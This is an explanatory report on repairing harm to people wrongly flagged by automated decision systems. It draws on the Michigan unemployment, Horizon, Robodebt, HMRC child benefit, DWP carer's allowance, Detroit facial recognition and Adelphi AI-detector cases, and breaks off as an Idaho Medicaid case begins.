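# Redress and reputational repair for people harmed by erroneous automated decisions

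## What a wrong automated decision does to a person

Redress for erroneous automated decisions means putting things right for people whom a computer system has wrongly marked as fraudsters, bad debtors, cheats or suspects. It includes reversing the decision, correcting records, paying money, apologising and giving practical support. Much of the difficulty arises because months or years can pass before anyone admits the error, and in the meantime other people act on it.

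Ruth's case is invented but resembles many real ones. She has lost her full-time job and claims unemployment benefit while working a few shifts in a shop. The benefit agency requires her to report her earnings weekly, but the shop pays her every two weeks, so she halves each payment. When she earns $180 one week and $300 the next, she reports $240 for each. The shop sends the agency the true weekly figures. The agency's computer compares them with Ruth's, finds a $60 shortfall in the second week and flags her. Over twenty weeks, it finds ten such shortfalls, totaling $600. The program ignores the other ten weeks, in which she over-reported by the same total.

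Nobody reviews the flag. The agency records a finding of fraud, adds a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, and posts the notice to Ruth's old address. She has thirty days to appeal and doesn't know it. She now owes $3,000 before interest. The agency takes her tax refund, then orders the shop to deduct money from her wages. The owner, who had her working the till, lets her go. A debt collector reports the balance to a credit bureau, which keeps files on people's borrowing for lenders to consult. A former colleague lives on Ruth's street, and soon the neighbours have heard that she stole from the benefit office. Eleven months later a caseworker reads her pay slips, cancels the finding and sends the money back.

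The first half of this story is based on Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system. Northern Express (2025) reported on a woman who halved her two-weekly pay, as Ruth did. The state's computer treated the mismatch as fraud, and the state took her tax refund. Michigan also had the same penalty, the thirty days and the power to seize money without going to court, according to the radio broadcaster Michigan Public (2015). It reported that David Vela, an electrician, learned of the charge against him only when his money started disappearing.

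### Decisions, appeals and redress

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a person makes mainly by following the system's output. Regulators may use a narrower definition. In the UK, the data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on which consultation closed in May 2026, applies its special rules only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no meaningful human judgement. Human review counts only if the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect and can change the outcome. The guidance also excludes some systems that apply a rule a human has already set, such as a till that accepts certain payment cards and rejects others. These limits help a company work out which safeguards it owes, but they are a poor guide to who needs repair, since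 Ruth would be no better off if a clerk had glanced at the screen and pressed a key.

Her flag was a false positive, meaning the system picked out someone who did not have the feature it was looking for. Joanna Redden, who co-directs a research group on the harms of data systems, says in Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* that some false positives are unavoidable, citing the mathematician Simon Williams. If Williams is right, an organisation that uses such a system can expect to wrong somebody, so it needs a means of repair from the first day.

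Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed. Definitions differ on how much the challenge must achieve. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) defines it as the ability to "contest, appeal, or challenge" algorithmic decisions. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) calls for the ability to challenge a decision "effectively". That word matters in cases like Ruth's. She had a right of appeal throughout her thirty days, but it was useless to her because the notice went to the wrong address.

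The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Remedy* distinguishes an appeal, which corrects the decision, from a remedy, which deals with its wider consequences. Other writers use the words more loosely. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes redress as enabling people both to challenge and to rectify the adverse effects of AI systems. The distinction matters because an appeal becomes less useful with time. If Ruth had won hers in the first month, before the agency touched her refund or wrote to her employer, she would have needed little else. By the eleventh month, even a complete win on appeal leaves most of the damage unrepaired.

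### What reversal restores and what it leaves

The lasting harm falls under five heads: money, records, reputation, lost opportunities, and health or family life.

Money is the easiest to give back, though a refund normally covers only what the organisation itself took. It doesn't cover the loan Ruth took out to pay her rent, or the wages she lost with her job. Michigan Public (2017) reported on a man who recovered his money after the state had been deducting it. To get by in the meantime he had worked twelve-hour days on almost no sleep. Larger debts do more. In Britain's Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon showed cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made the people who ran its branches pay them. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), describes postmasters who sold homes and businesses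 below their value to cover these debts. One of them, Harjinder Butoy, had bought his branch with a redundancy payment and a loan from his brother. The Post Office accused him of stealing about £206,000 in all, and in 2008 a court convicted him on ten of the eleven counts. He went bankrupt in prison, waited ten years for his discharge, and has never repaid his brother. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in 2021, which cancelled none of that. (The inquiry heard such accounts without letting the Post Office challenge them, and its chair made no findings about the details of individual cases.)

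In Michigan, people also filed for bankruptcy after being falsely accused. The Michigan House Democrats, citing the state agency, put their number at 1,100. Some of them may have been heading for bankruptcy anyway, since they had recently lost their jobs.

Records are harder to correct because they get copied. The original record is the entry in which the organisation that made the decision first stored the error. A copy is any later appearance of the error elsewhere, such as another database, a news report, a search result or an AI system's answer. When the caseworker cancels the finding against Ruth, she changes only the original record. The debt collector, the credit bureau and the shop will go on relying on their copies until somebody tells them otherwise. A copy can also feed the next decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents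 as fraudsters and put many of them on a blacklist. *Youth-Centered Intervention to Lower the Threshold to Municipal Support* (Lutkenhaus and van Ette, 2026) reports that everyone on the blacklist then faced stricter scrutiny of all future benefit and tax applications.

Some of the records that an error leaves behind are accurate, and these are the hardest to remedy. A person whom a false debt drives into bankruptcy has still gone bankrupt. The newspapers that covered Butoy's conviction, among them *The Daily Telegraph* and the *Punjab Times*, reported a verdict that a court had given. Proving the original error does not make these later records false, so a right to have false records corrected may not cover them. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*, relaying a report in the *Detroit Free Press*, describes the damage to the Michigan claimants'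 chances of getting credit or buying a home as irreversible.

Reversing a wrong decision gives the person a fact to point to, but other people may not hear about it. Between 50 and 60 people whom prosecutors charged on Horizon evidence were never convicted, so in law they had nothing to clear. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that many of them were still ostracised, especially where their branch had closed, and that an acquittal usually got far less publicity than a conviction would have. Years of national coverage have not settled the question of guilt locally either. The Inquiry's *Communities Paper* (2026), which draws on anonymous accounts, describes a man who was asked to leave his village pub because other customers stayed away when he was there. He still does not feel able to go back to the village, and believes many people there think him guilty. Others had heard neighbours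 say that their compensation was "not deserved". These accounts come from people who chose to come forward, and they are better evidence of how the accused feel than of what their neighbours believe, but those feelings may be what matters when someone is deciding whether to go back to the pub.

Reversing a wrong decision does least for lost opportunities. The person becomes eligible again, but the vacancy has gone to someone else and years of possible career growth have passed. Ruth can truthfully tell the next employer that she is not a fraudster, but she cannot get her old shifts back. Convicted postmasters told the inquiry that they had lost professional qualifications, taken work below their skills, and retired on a state pension when they had expected the proceeds of a business. Butoy has not found a job since he left prison. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused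 by Michigan's fraud system* reported that a lawyer for the wrongly accused asked for damages for harm to job prospects and credit ratings, on top of refunds.

The best numbers on health come from *Mental health outcomes and social experiences of sub-postmasters and sub-postmistresses*, a survey by Growns, Kukucka and colleagues of 101 people caught up in the Post Office scandal. On standard questionnaires, about 67% scored above the clinical cut-off for post-traumatic stress and 60% above that for depression. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate that 4.8% of UK armed forces personnel have post-traumatic stress disorder. Symptoms were about as common among people who had only been investigated as among those with a criminal conviction, and about as common among people who had received compensation as among those who had not. The British Psychological Society's *Post Office scandal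 victims experienced 'clinically significant' rates of PTSD* (2024) adds that it made no difference whether a wrongful conviction had been overturned.

The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether any of them had improved after a payment or a successful appeal. Those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to receive money, which would hide a benefit, and a sample of 101 is too small to detect modest differences. The survey does show that people can still be unwell after their case is closed. A smaller study, *Only Making Things Worse* (Shefer, Henderson and colleagues, 2016), supports this with interviews of 17 people with mental illness who had lost disability benefits in England and won them back on appeal. They described anxiety over the missing income and considerable stress from the official procedures they had to go through to win, which seemed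 "never-ending". *Psychological support for people affected by scandals* (Carlisle, Cyhlarova and colleagues, 2025) found little published work on the psychological effects of failings by state institutions, or on how prolonged official denial makes those effects worse.

The harm extends to families. About two thirds of those who responded to the inquiry's listening project said the scandal had affected their family and relationships, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *65% of people affected by the Horizon scandal*. Some of their children were bullied. In the Netherlands, Lutkenhaus and van Ette interviewed only ten young people from accused families, who described chronic stress, shame, and a distrust of government so strong that many ignored official letters. Offers of help also arrive as official letters, so people who ignore them can miss support. The city of Rotterdam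 could not reach many of the people it was supposed to support, and eventually commissioned a rap video to reach them.

### Why older and simpler systems are relevant

Few of these cases involve anything that an engineer would call artificial intelligence. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out welfare debt notices automatically, relied on averaging people's income over a year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, was treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight and so appeared to owe a debt. Horizon was bookkeeping software with bugs. The Dutch authorities did use algorithmic risk profiling to select families, but officials then checked the files by hand and demanded full repayment, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or invoice. A more accurate algorithm would have spared some of those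 families, but the full-repayment rule would still have ruined the others.

The technology behind a wrong decision makes little difference to the person it harms. Redden describes how Robodebt recipients had to disprove their debts with pay slips up to seven years old. Postmasters had to account for losses that had never happened. Once an error has reached a debt collector or a newspaper, removing it takes the same work whatever caused it. These older cases are worth studying because they have run long enough to show which repairs lasted.

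The systems differ in how easily the cause of an error can be traced. Anyone can check an averaging rule by hand, and an agency can rerun it across all its files to see whom it wronged. Horizon's faults were intermittent, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the software could produce false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it was introduced, but it took a lawsuit by about 555 of them for a court to accept that the software could be at fault. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data, adds another obstacle because there may be no single line of code to blame. Commercial secrecy can make this worse. Redden gives the example of scores that predict reoffending, which wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk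 twice as often as white ones. The models are proprietary, so outsiders struggle to explain why. Conventional software can also be hard to check, as Horizon was, and the Post Office insisted for years that its figures were right.

### The order of repair

Repair has a natural order. The agency first has to stop taking Ruth's money, because each week of deductions adds to what it must later put right. It then has to find the other claimants whose employers pay every two weeks, many of whom will never have appealed. Those whose cases remain in dispute need a real chance to contest them. The next steps are to correct the original record and then the copies, and to clear the person's name, which for some means having a court quash a conviction. Compensation comes last because nobody can calculate a loss that is still growing. But few people can afford to wait that long, and someone facing eviction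 needs an interim payment while the earlier steps are under way.

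## Stopping the harm and finding everyone affected

To stop the harm in Ruth's case, the benefit agency would suspend all decisions based on the program's flags, call off the debt collector, end the deductions from her wages and restart any benefit it had withheld. It would also tell its staff not to delete any files, because it needs the old ones to find other wronged claimants.

That search is a look-back audit, in which the responsible organisation reviews past decisions to find people wronged by the same fault, whether or not they complained. Switching the system off does not find these people. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but that cases in which they once used it remain in the criminal justice system.

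### Child benefit in 2025

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to families living in the UK. In August 2025 it began a crackdown on parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming. The Home Office compared airline passenger data with the list of claimants and flagged those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC knew the data had limits. Passengers who cancelled a trip could still appear in it, and people who flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs that claimants still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full launch, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check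 too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments by hand. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence of where a family lived beyond the travel match.

Around mid-October HMRC realised it had to act. It stopped opening new cases at the end of the month, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240, more than in any other week. If the families in those cases were as likely to be eligible as the rest, pausing a week earlier would have spared about 3,000 eligible families.

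HMRC then quickly trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, applied it to everyone whose payments it had suspended, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other parents confirm their eligibility by phone and gave them four more weeks to send evidence. When it resumed the drive in March 2026, it started with only 50 new cases a week and gave families a month to reply before suspending payments.

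Published counts of people whose Child Benefit was wrongly suspended vary. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives more than 17,000 families, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives over 8,000. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs in a September 2026 letter that about 14,400 of the 23,700 people whose cases had closed were eligible. The National Audit Office may have left out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, which would explain most of the difference between its figure and his.

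### Whether to pause collection

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made a different choice over carer's allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone. A carer who earns more than a weekly limit loses the whole payment, so when wages are irregular, entitlement can depend on how officials average them. From April 2015 to September 2025, the department's guidance on averaging did not match the law, and some carers built up debts they may not have owed. The error was in instructions to staff rather than in software, but finding the people affected involves the same work.

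In April 2026 the DWP began to reassess more than 200,000 cases. It expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). It kept collecting debts during the reassessment, as the minister, Stephen Timms, had confirmed it would in a February answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* reports that the department sent 1,400 demands in January alone. MPs objected in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Carers Allowance* (2026), a letter asking Timms for the costs and benefits of issuing demands that the department might later have to cancel.

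Timms cited the department's duty to taxpayers, and the department's own forecast gives him some support. If the forecast is right, around seven in eight cases will not change, so a general pause would mostly hold up valid debts. But a pause only delays collecting a valid debt, whereas collecting an invalid one can take a carer's rent money, and a later refund will not cover the consequences. This favours pausing when a review will take months. The decision is harder when the review may last years, as this one may, since its funding runs to 2028/29. A cheaper compromise would be to start the review with the carers from whom the department is still taking money.

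Individual waivers are a poor substitute for finding everyone affected. The DWP received 18 requests to waive carer's allowance debts in 2025/26 and approved three, according to a September answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). The department considers a waiver only if there is evidence that repayment harms the health or welfare of the debtor or their family, so a carer whose debt is wrong can still fail to qualify.

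### How many errors complaints leave behind

Suppose a system flags 100,000 people and 20,000 of the flags (20%) are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly flagged people appeal and 70% of those 1,000 appeals succeed, the organisation corrects 700 errors and leaves 19,300. A manager who counted only the successful appeals would put the error rate at 0.7%. Even if fairer hearings led every appeal to succeed, 19,000 errors would remain.

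Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of the 100,000 flags at random, read the files and find 200 errors. Their best estimate is that 20% of all the flags are wrong. The sample may by chance contain slightly too many or too few errors, so the estimate has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.5 percentage points. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that roughly 17,500 to 22,500 flags are wrong. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of flags, so 1,000 files would give the same percentage margin for a million flags. Halving the margin would take 4,000 files.

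That margin covers only random sampling error. If the auditors overlooked a fifth of the errors, they would find 160 and estimate a range of about 13,700 to 18,300, which excludes the true figure. The sample also has to be random. Cases the organisation has already closed are not a random sample, because the easy ones close first. HMRC had found only 8% of its closed cases ineligible at the end of December 2025, but 41% by the end of February.

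HMRC's records also suggest that complaints are a poor way to detect errors like these. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise that autumn, but phone calls about the travel-data cases rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 2,156 four weeks later. Much of that increase came from the growing number of cases, but calls also rose from 4% of open cases to 13%.

### Four ways to find people

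The quickest method is to correct the rule and rerun it on the old cases, because nobody has to complain, answer a letter or find a pay slip. HMRC did this with its payroll check, but the 5,327 payments it restored were only about 37% of the eligible total, probably because parents who are self-employed or at home with a baby have no current payroll record. A rerun misses anyone whose file lacks the fact that would clear them. It also requires the organisation to understand the fault, which it may not if the fault is intermittent, as Horizon's was. A rerun also cannot identify every kind of bad decision. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the department rescinded almost 200 penalties because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", and someone has to read the file to judge the evidence.

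Where the corrected rule calls for judgement, staff have to apply it by hand, which costs much more. In an earlier exercise, described in Parallel Parliament (2026), the DWP reviewed 350,000 disability benefit cases and made 48,000 payments totalling £270 million, or about one payment for every seven cases. Such a review can also find only the people within its scope. The DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* excludes carers whose overpayments had causes other than the averaging guidance, even if they have good grounds for complaint.

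Sampling takes little work, but it identifies few of the people affected. The auditors in the example read 1,000 files and found 200 people who had been wrongly flagged, leaving some 19,800 unidentified. Sampling is more useful for estimating how many remain. Suppose the organisation reruns the corrected rule and clears 12,000 people. The other 88,000 flags still contain 8,000 errors. A second random sample of 1,000 would find about 91 of them and give an estimate of roughly 6,400 to 9,600 errors among the 88,000, which would show that the search is not finished.

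A simple random sample can also include too few people from a small, badly affected group to reveal the problem. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked as if they had never returned. According to Marks, HMRC opened cases on 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. A random sample of 1,000 from the whole exercise would have included only about 35 of the 826. Auditors who suspect such a problem should draw extra files from the group and give the group's files less weight when estimating the total.

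Contacting everyone can reach people whom staff cannot clear from the files. In the worked example, it also means writing to 80,000 people whom the system flagged correctly, and it misses anyone who has moved or who dreads official letters. Staff must then deal with the replies. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about its 23,794 cases. It had sent people who travelled to European Economic Area countries an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Confirming eligibility by phone was much easier, but it may have let some ineligible claimants keep their payments. HMRC believes the phone checks help explain why the auditors counted 38% of cases as ineligible in the full launch, against 54% in the pilot.

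Inviting people to claim is the cheapest approach at the start, but it will usually find the fewest of those affected. HMRC offered compensation to parents who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 of them. It told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. Many families may have had little left to claim once HMRC had backdated their payments, but the figure of 51 out of some 14,000 reflects how many applied more than how many suffered. Claims are also hard to forecast, and the planners of the Horizon compensation schemes underestimated how many they would receive.

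### Detroit's review of facial-recognition cases

In June 2024 Detroit's police agreed to a look-back audit to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), gave the department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to complete the audit. Its auditors had to use a log of search requests that began on 22 February 2017 to identify every case, up to 10 August 2023, in which a search produced a lead and an arrest or warrant followed. For each case, they had to record whether officers had used a line-up and what independent evidence the officers had. The police had to notify the prosecutor if an arrest rested on the match alone, or on only the match and a line-up.

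This design's great strength is that it does not depend on complaints. But the audit clause does not require the police to notify the people they arrested or to publish anything. The audit also checks whether officers had other evidence, not whether they had the right person, so it could miss an innocent person against whom there was other weak evidence.

In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that the department had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. No summary appears to have been made public since. The department also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, even though the audit required it to list the arrests. The settlement may have done more for future suspects. The police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and the department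 attributes the fall to the stricter rules that came with the settlement. There is no public evidence that the audit has helped anyone arrested before those rules took effect.

### When the records have gone

Detroit could start its review from a log. New York City's Department of Investigation found gaps in how the police keep records of their facial-recognition work, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A similar review there would have weaker records to start from.

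An order to preserve data should cover the information used in each decision, the version of the rule or model staff used, the result, the letters they sent, and the dates and amounts of any money taken or withheld. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many families had received the 14-page letter, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. Staff also need to keep the wrong entry in a restricted history when they correct the live record, or nobody will be able to show what happened.

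The DWP may already have deleted the files on older carer's allowance cases, because data protection rules do not let it keep personal data longer than necessary. It planned to open an online form for those carers in late 2026. They would have to apply for a review instead of getting one automatically, and some may not apply. A carer may no longer have her wage slips from 2016, and insisting on them would repeat one of the worst features of Robodebt. An employer, a bank or the tax authority may still hold the figures, and the department is better placed than the carer to ask for them.

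If nobody has the records, the department must decide how far to take people at their word. Timms promised "a fair approach" to these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance Overpayments Debate* (2026). The cost of accepting claims without proof depends on how common the error was. In Northern Ireland, HMRC could have restored all 826 payments without asking for proof and been wrong about only 82. If the DWP's forecast of one in eight also holds for the older carers, accepting every claim could mean paying seven people who lost nothing for each one who did. However, the people who fill in the form will not be typical. The department could read a sample of surviving files from the same years before it sets the standard of proof.

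Carers whose files survive are also waiting. In an October 2026 answer, also published as UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), Timms described how staff were dealing with people who got in touch before their reassessment, but gave no results.

### What to tell people, and who should tell them

Lawyers may advise against admitting error in a notice because the recipient could use it in court. Detroit's settlement states that it is not an admission of liability. The advice is easier to defend while the facts are in dispute than after an organisation has found the fault and started refunding money. By then, a vague letter gives the organisation little protection and leaves the recipient without proof of the error to show an employer or a lender.

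An agency can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the fault from its effect on the individual in the notice. The DWP can tell all 200,000 people that its averaging guidance was wrong and that it is checking whether this changed their debt, without promising anyone a refund. Once an agency has finished a case, it can be specific. Ruth's letter should say that the program mishandled two-weekly pay, that she did not commit fraud, that she owes nothing and that the agency has stopped collecting.

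Officials have not always been so direct. Timms told MPs that the guidance "was wrong from 2015 for 10 years". The DWP's press release instead called it "unclear" and "confusing", as though carers had misread it. Carers UK explains that it was internal guidance, which the department's own decision makers followed. In a November 2025 letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2025), HMRC's chief executive apologised because the way HMRC had expanded its checks "impacted some of our customers". A parent could not use that apology to show that HMRC had wrongly stopped her money. No one in these cases tested which wording brings more replies.

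People who distrust the sender may not read the message at all. Some young people from accused Dutch families, for example, ignored official letters. The surest way to reach such people is to require no reply. HMRC restored payments automatically, and the DWP has told most carers that they need do nothing. When the DWP does need a reply, it plans to send text messages as well as letters, and to work with charities such as Carers UK and Carers Trust, which has a network of 130 local services. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Social Security and Disability* (2026) adds that the department tested its communications with carers' organisations. A charity's explanation of a letter cannot make up for what the department does in the meantime. A carer who received a repayment demand in January has some reason to ignore a text from the same department asking about her earnings.

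## Contesting a single decision

A look-back audit can take years, and many organisations never carry one out. Anyone who cannot wait for one has to challenge the decision alone.

If Ruth's notice had reached her, she could have asked the agency how to avoid another flag, and a helpful clerk would have told her to report what she earned each week instead of half her pay slip. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better result next time. She could also have contested the finding by asking the agency to cancel it, because she had never hidden any income. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls recourse forward-looking because it aims to change a future decision, and contestability backward-looking because it aims to change a past one.

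The organisation's incentives also differ between the two requests. It has little reason to hold anything back from someone who wants recourse, because that person accepts the decision. When someone contests the decision, they are alleging a mistake, and the organisation may lose money or trust by admitting it. The clerk's advice to Ruth would be sound, but she would still owe $3,000 if she got nothing else.

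### From notice to result

To challenge a decision, a person needs to receive notice of it in time to act. Ruth's notice went to an old address, although the agency later easily found her employer, a shop that knew where she lived. Even so, a time limit that ran from the day she received the notice would have protected her.

Ruth then needs reasons she can answer. A letter stating only that her reported earnings were inaccurate would not give her enough detail to respond. A useful letter would list the ten weeks, give her figure and the shop's figure for each, and state the rule under which a mismatch counted as fraud.

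Reasons are of limited use to someone who cannot check them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify the score or test what would have changed it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had reached a result. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that this gap does not prove that evidence wins cases, because a strong case may lead to both disclosure and victory. Lawyers also turn away cases they cannot prove, so the collection probably misses many challenges that failed for lack of evidence. Stewart also classified all the cases himself. Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had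 explained its decision in detail, vaguely or not at all. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

The next step is the chance to answer. Organisations often undermine it by demanding too much evidence too early, as Robodebt did with old pay slips. Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. To start a review, a person would need to show only a serious possibility of error. Ruth's pay slips, which show that she is paid every two weeks, would easily meet that standard. If the agency required full proof before opening her file, she would have to do the reviewer's job herself.

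The reviewer has to be independent of the first decision, have the authority to reverse it, and know what counts as a good reason to do so. Stewart lists the lack of standards for reversal as a separate failure, because a reviewer with unlimited discretion can reject anyone's appeal. In practice the reviewer is often a colleague of the person who made the decision, or the same person.

The organisation should suspend the decision during the review. Stewart's list of failures leaves this step out, but suspension often determines how much damage remains afterwards. If Ruth's agency had kept deducting money until her hearing, she could have won the appeal and still lost her job. Automatic suspension gives people a reason to file hopeless appeals, but an agency can limit this by deciding appeals quickly.

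The last step is a written result that addresses the person's main points. A one-line refusal gives her nothing to take to a court, and even if she succeeds, she may need a fuller explanation to show an employer why the agency changed its mind. Some organisations also admit an error but do not act on it. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that does not update the record.

### Why an explanation can miss the error

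Much of the research on explaining algorithms concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result: "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Huang and Grote describe Aisha, an imaginary buyer whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts look too large for her income. The bank's figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or an old record. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below some limit, she can work out that her ratio is already below it. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, the explanation may be true, but she will start saving for a deposit she does not need.

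*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the problem formally. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold, τ. Ideally it would compare τ with p(x), where x is the true facts about the applicant and p is the true relationship between such facts and repayment. In practice it compares τ with p̂(x̃), where x̃ is the information on file and p̂ is the relationship the model has learned. The decision can be wrong because p̂ differs from p or because x̃ differs from x. A counterfactual explanation describes how changes to x̃ would change the model's prediction. It starts from the file as it stands, so even a perfectly accurate explanation need not reveal that the file is wrong.

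Explanations are also weak evidence against the model. Suppose one shows that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a bigger loan, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is right, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models do, and the decision about her may still be correct.

One paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the person's data that changed the result. To show this, the person must be able to see the data and find out what the model would have decided with the correct information.

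Disagreement between equally accurate models can also be a reason to doubt a decision. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong in her case. That seems enough to require a human review, though hardly enough to order the bank to make the loan. However, if all 100 models use the same wrong entry in her file, they may all reject her, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

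The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model left out. In Ruth's case, the shop's weekly figures and the mismatch were both accurate, but the program did not account for how often the shop paid her. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. A human usually has to review such evidence, because a model built without that fact cannot calculate what difference it makes.

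Several of these researchers propose letting people test the system themselves. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old called Maria learns that a hiring program gave her a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needed. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to explain the difference. Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries so that nobody could map the whole model. Huang and Grote also want a limit, partly for privacy, and suggest providing case workers because people often do not know which facts about themselves matter. Nobody has yet shown that these proposals lead to more corrections.

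For wrong input data, Huang and Grote recommend that the bank take the much cheaper step of showing applicants their record and asking whether it is right. They say this guarantees that any error will come to light, which is optimistic because people overlook mistakes even in forms they filled in themselves. Still, this check would probably have helped Aisha more than any explanation of the model.

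### The student and the AI detector

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, is autistic. In November 2024 he handed in an essay for a world civilisation course, written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin, a service that estimates whether a text is machine-written, gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor marked it zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI authorship.

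On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the office to reach its own decision, but that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed on 5 December. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later, adding that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

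Orion Newby's penalty was light, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that his parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion. "I didn't want to be known as a plagiarist," Newby told CBS News.

He sued in July 2025 and won in January 2026. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, a state trial court judgment, Marber (2026) found the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The judge held that the professor's email undermined his own accusation. Adelphi had also broken its own rules, which promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. The officer had not considered the results from the other detectors, and he had made the right of appeal meaningless by deciding the appeal against his own ruling. Adelphi argued that a separate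 academic integrity code governed the case, but Marber found nothing in the student code that excluded plagiarism. She annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from his record. She refused his other requests, including the return of his tuition fees and payment of his costs.

Marber did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. That goes further than the judgment, but it may have helped his reputation more. The evidence on authorship was weak on both sides. The disagreement among the three detectors casts doubt on the two scores of 0% as well as the 100% score. Drafts or a statement from the tutor would have been better evidence.

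The law firm LCW advises schools to assign appeals to someone who took no part in the original decision (*Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student*, 2026). A new reviewer will not be enough if that person only asks whether the first decision looked reasonable. Adelphi's officer told Newby that other faculty had also reviewed the matter, Newsday reported, but Newby still had to go to court to clear his record.

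### Fourteen years in Idaho

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for daily support for adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho's health department used a formula to set each person's annual budget, and some people's budgets fell sharply. Their class action began on 18 January 2012, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them.

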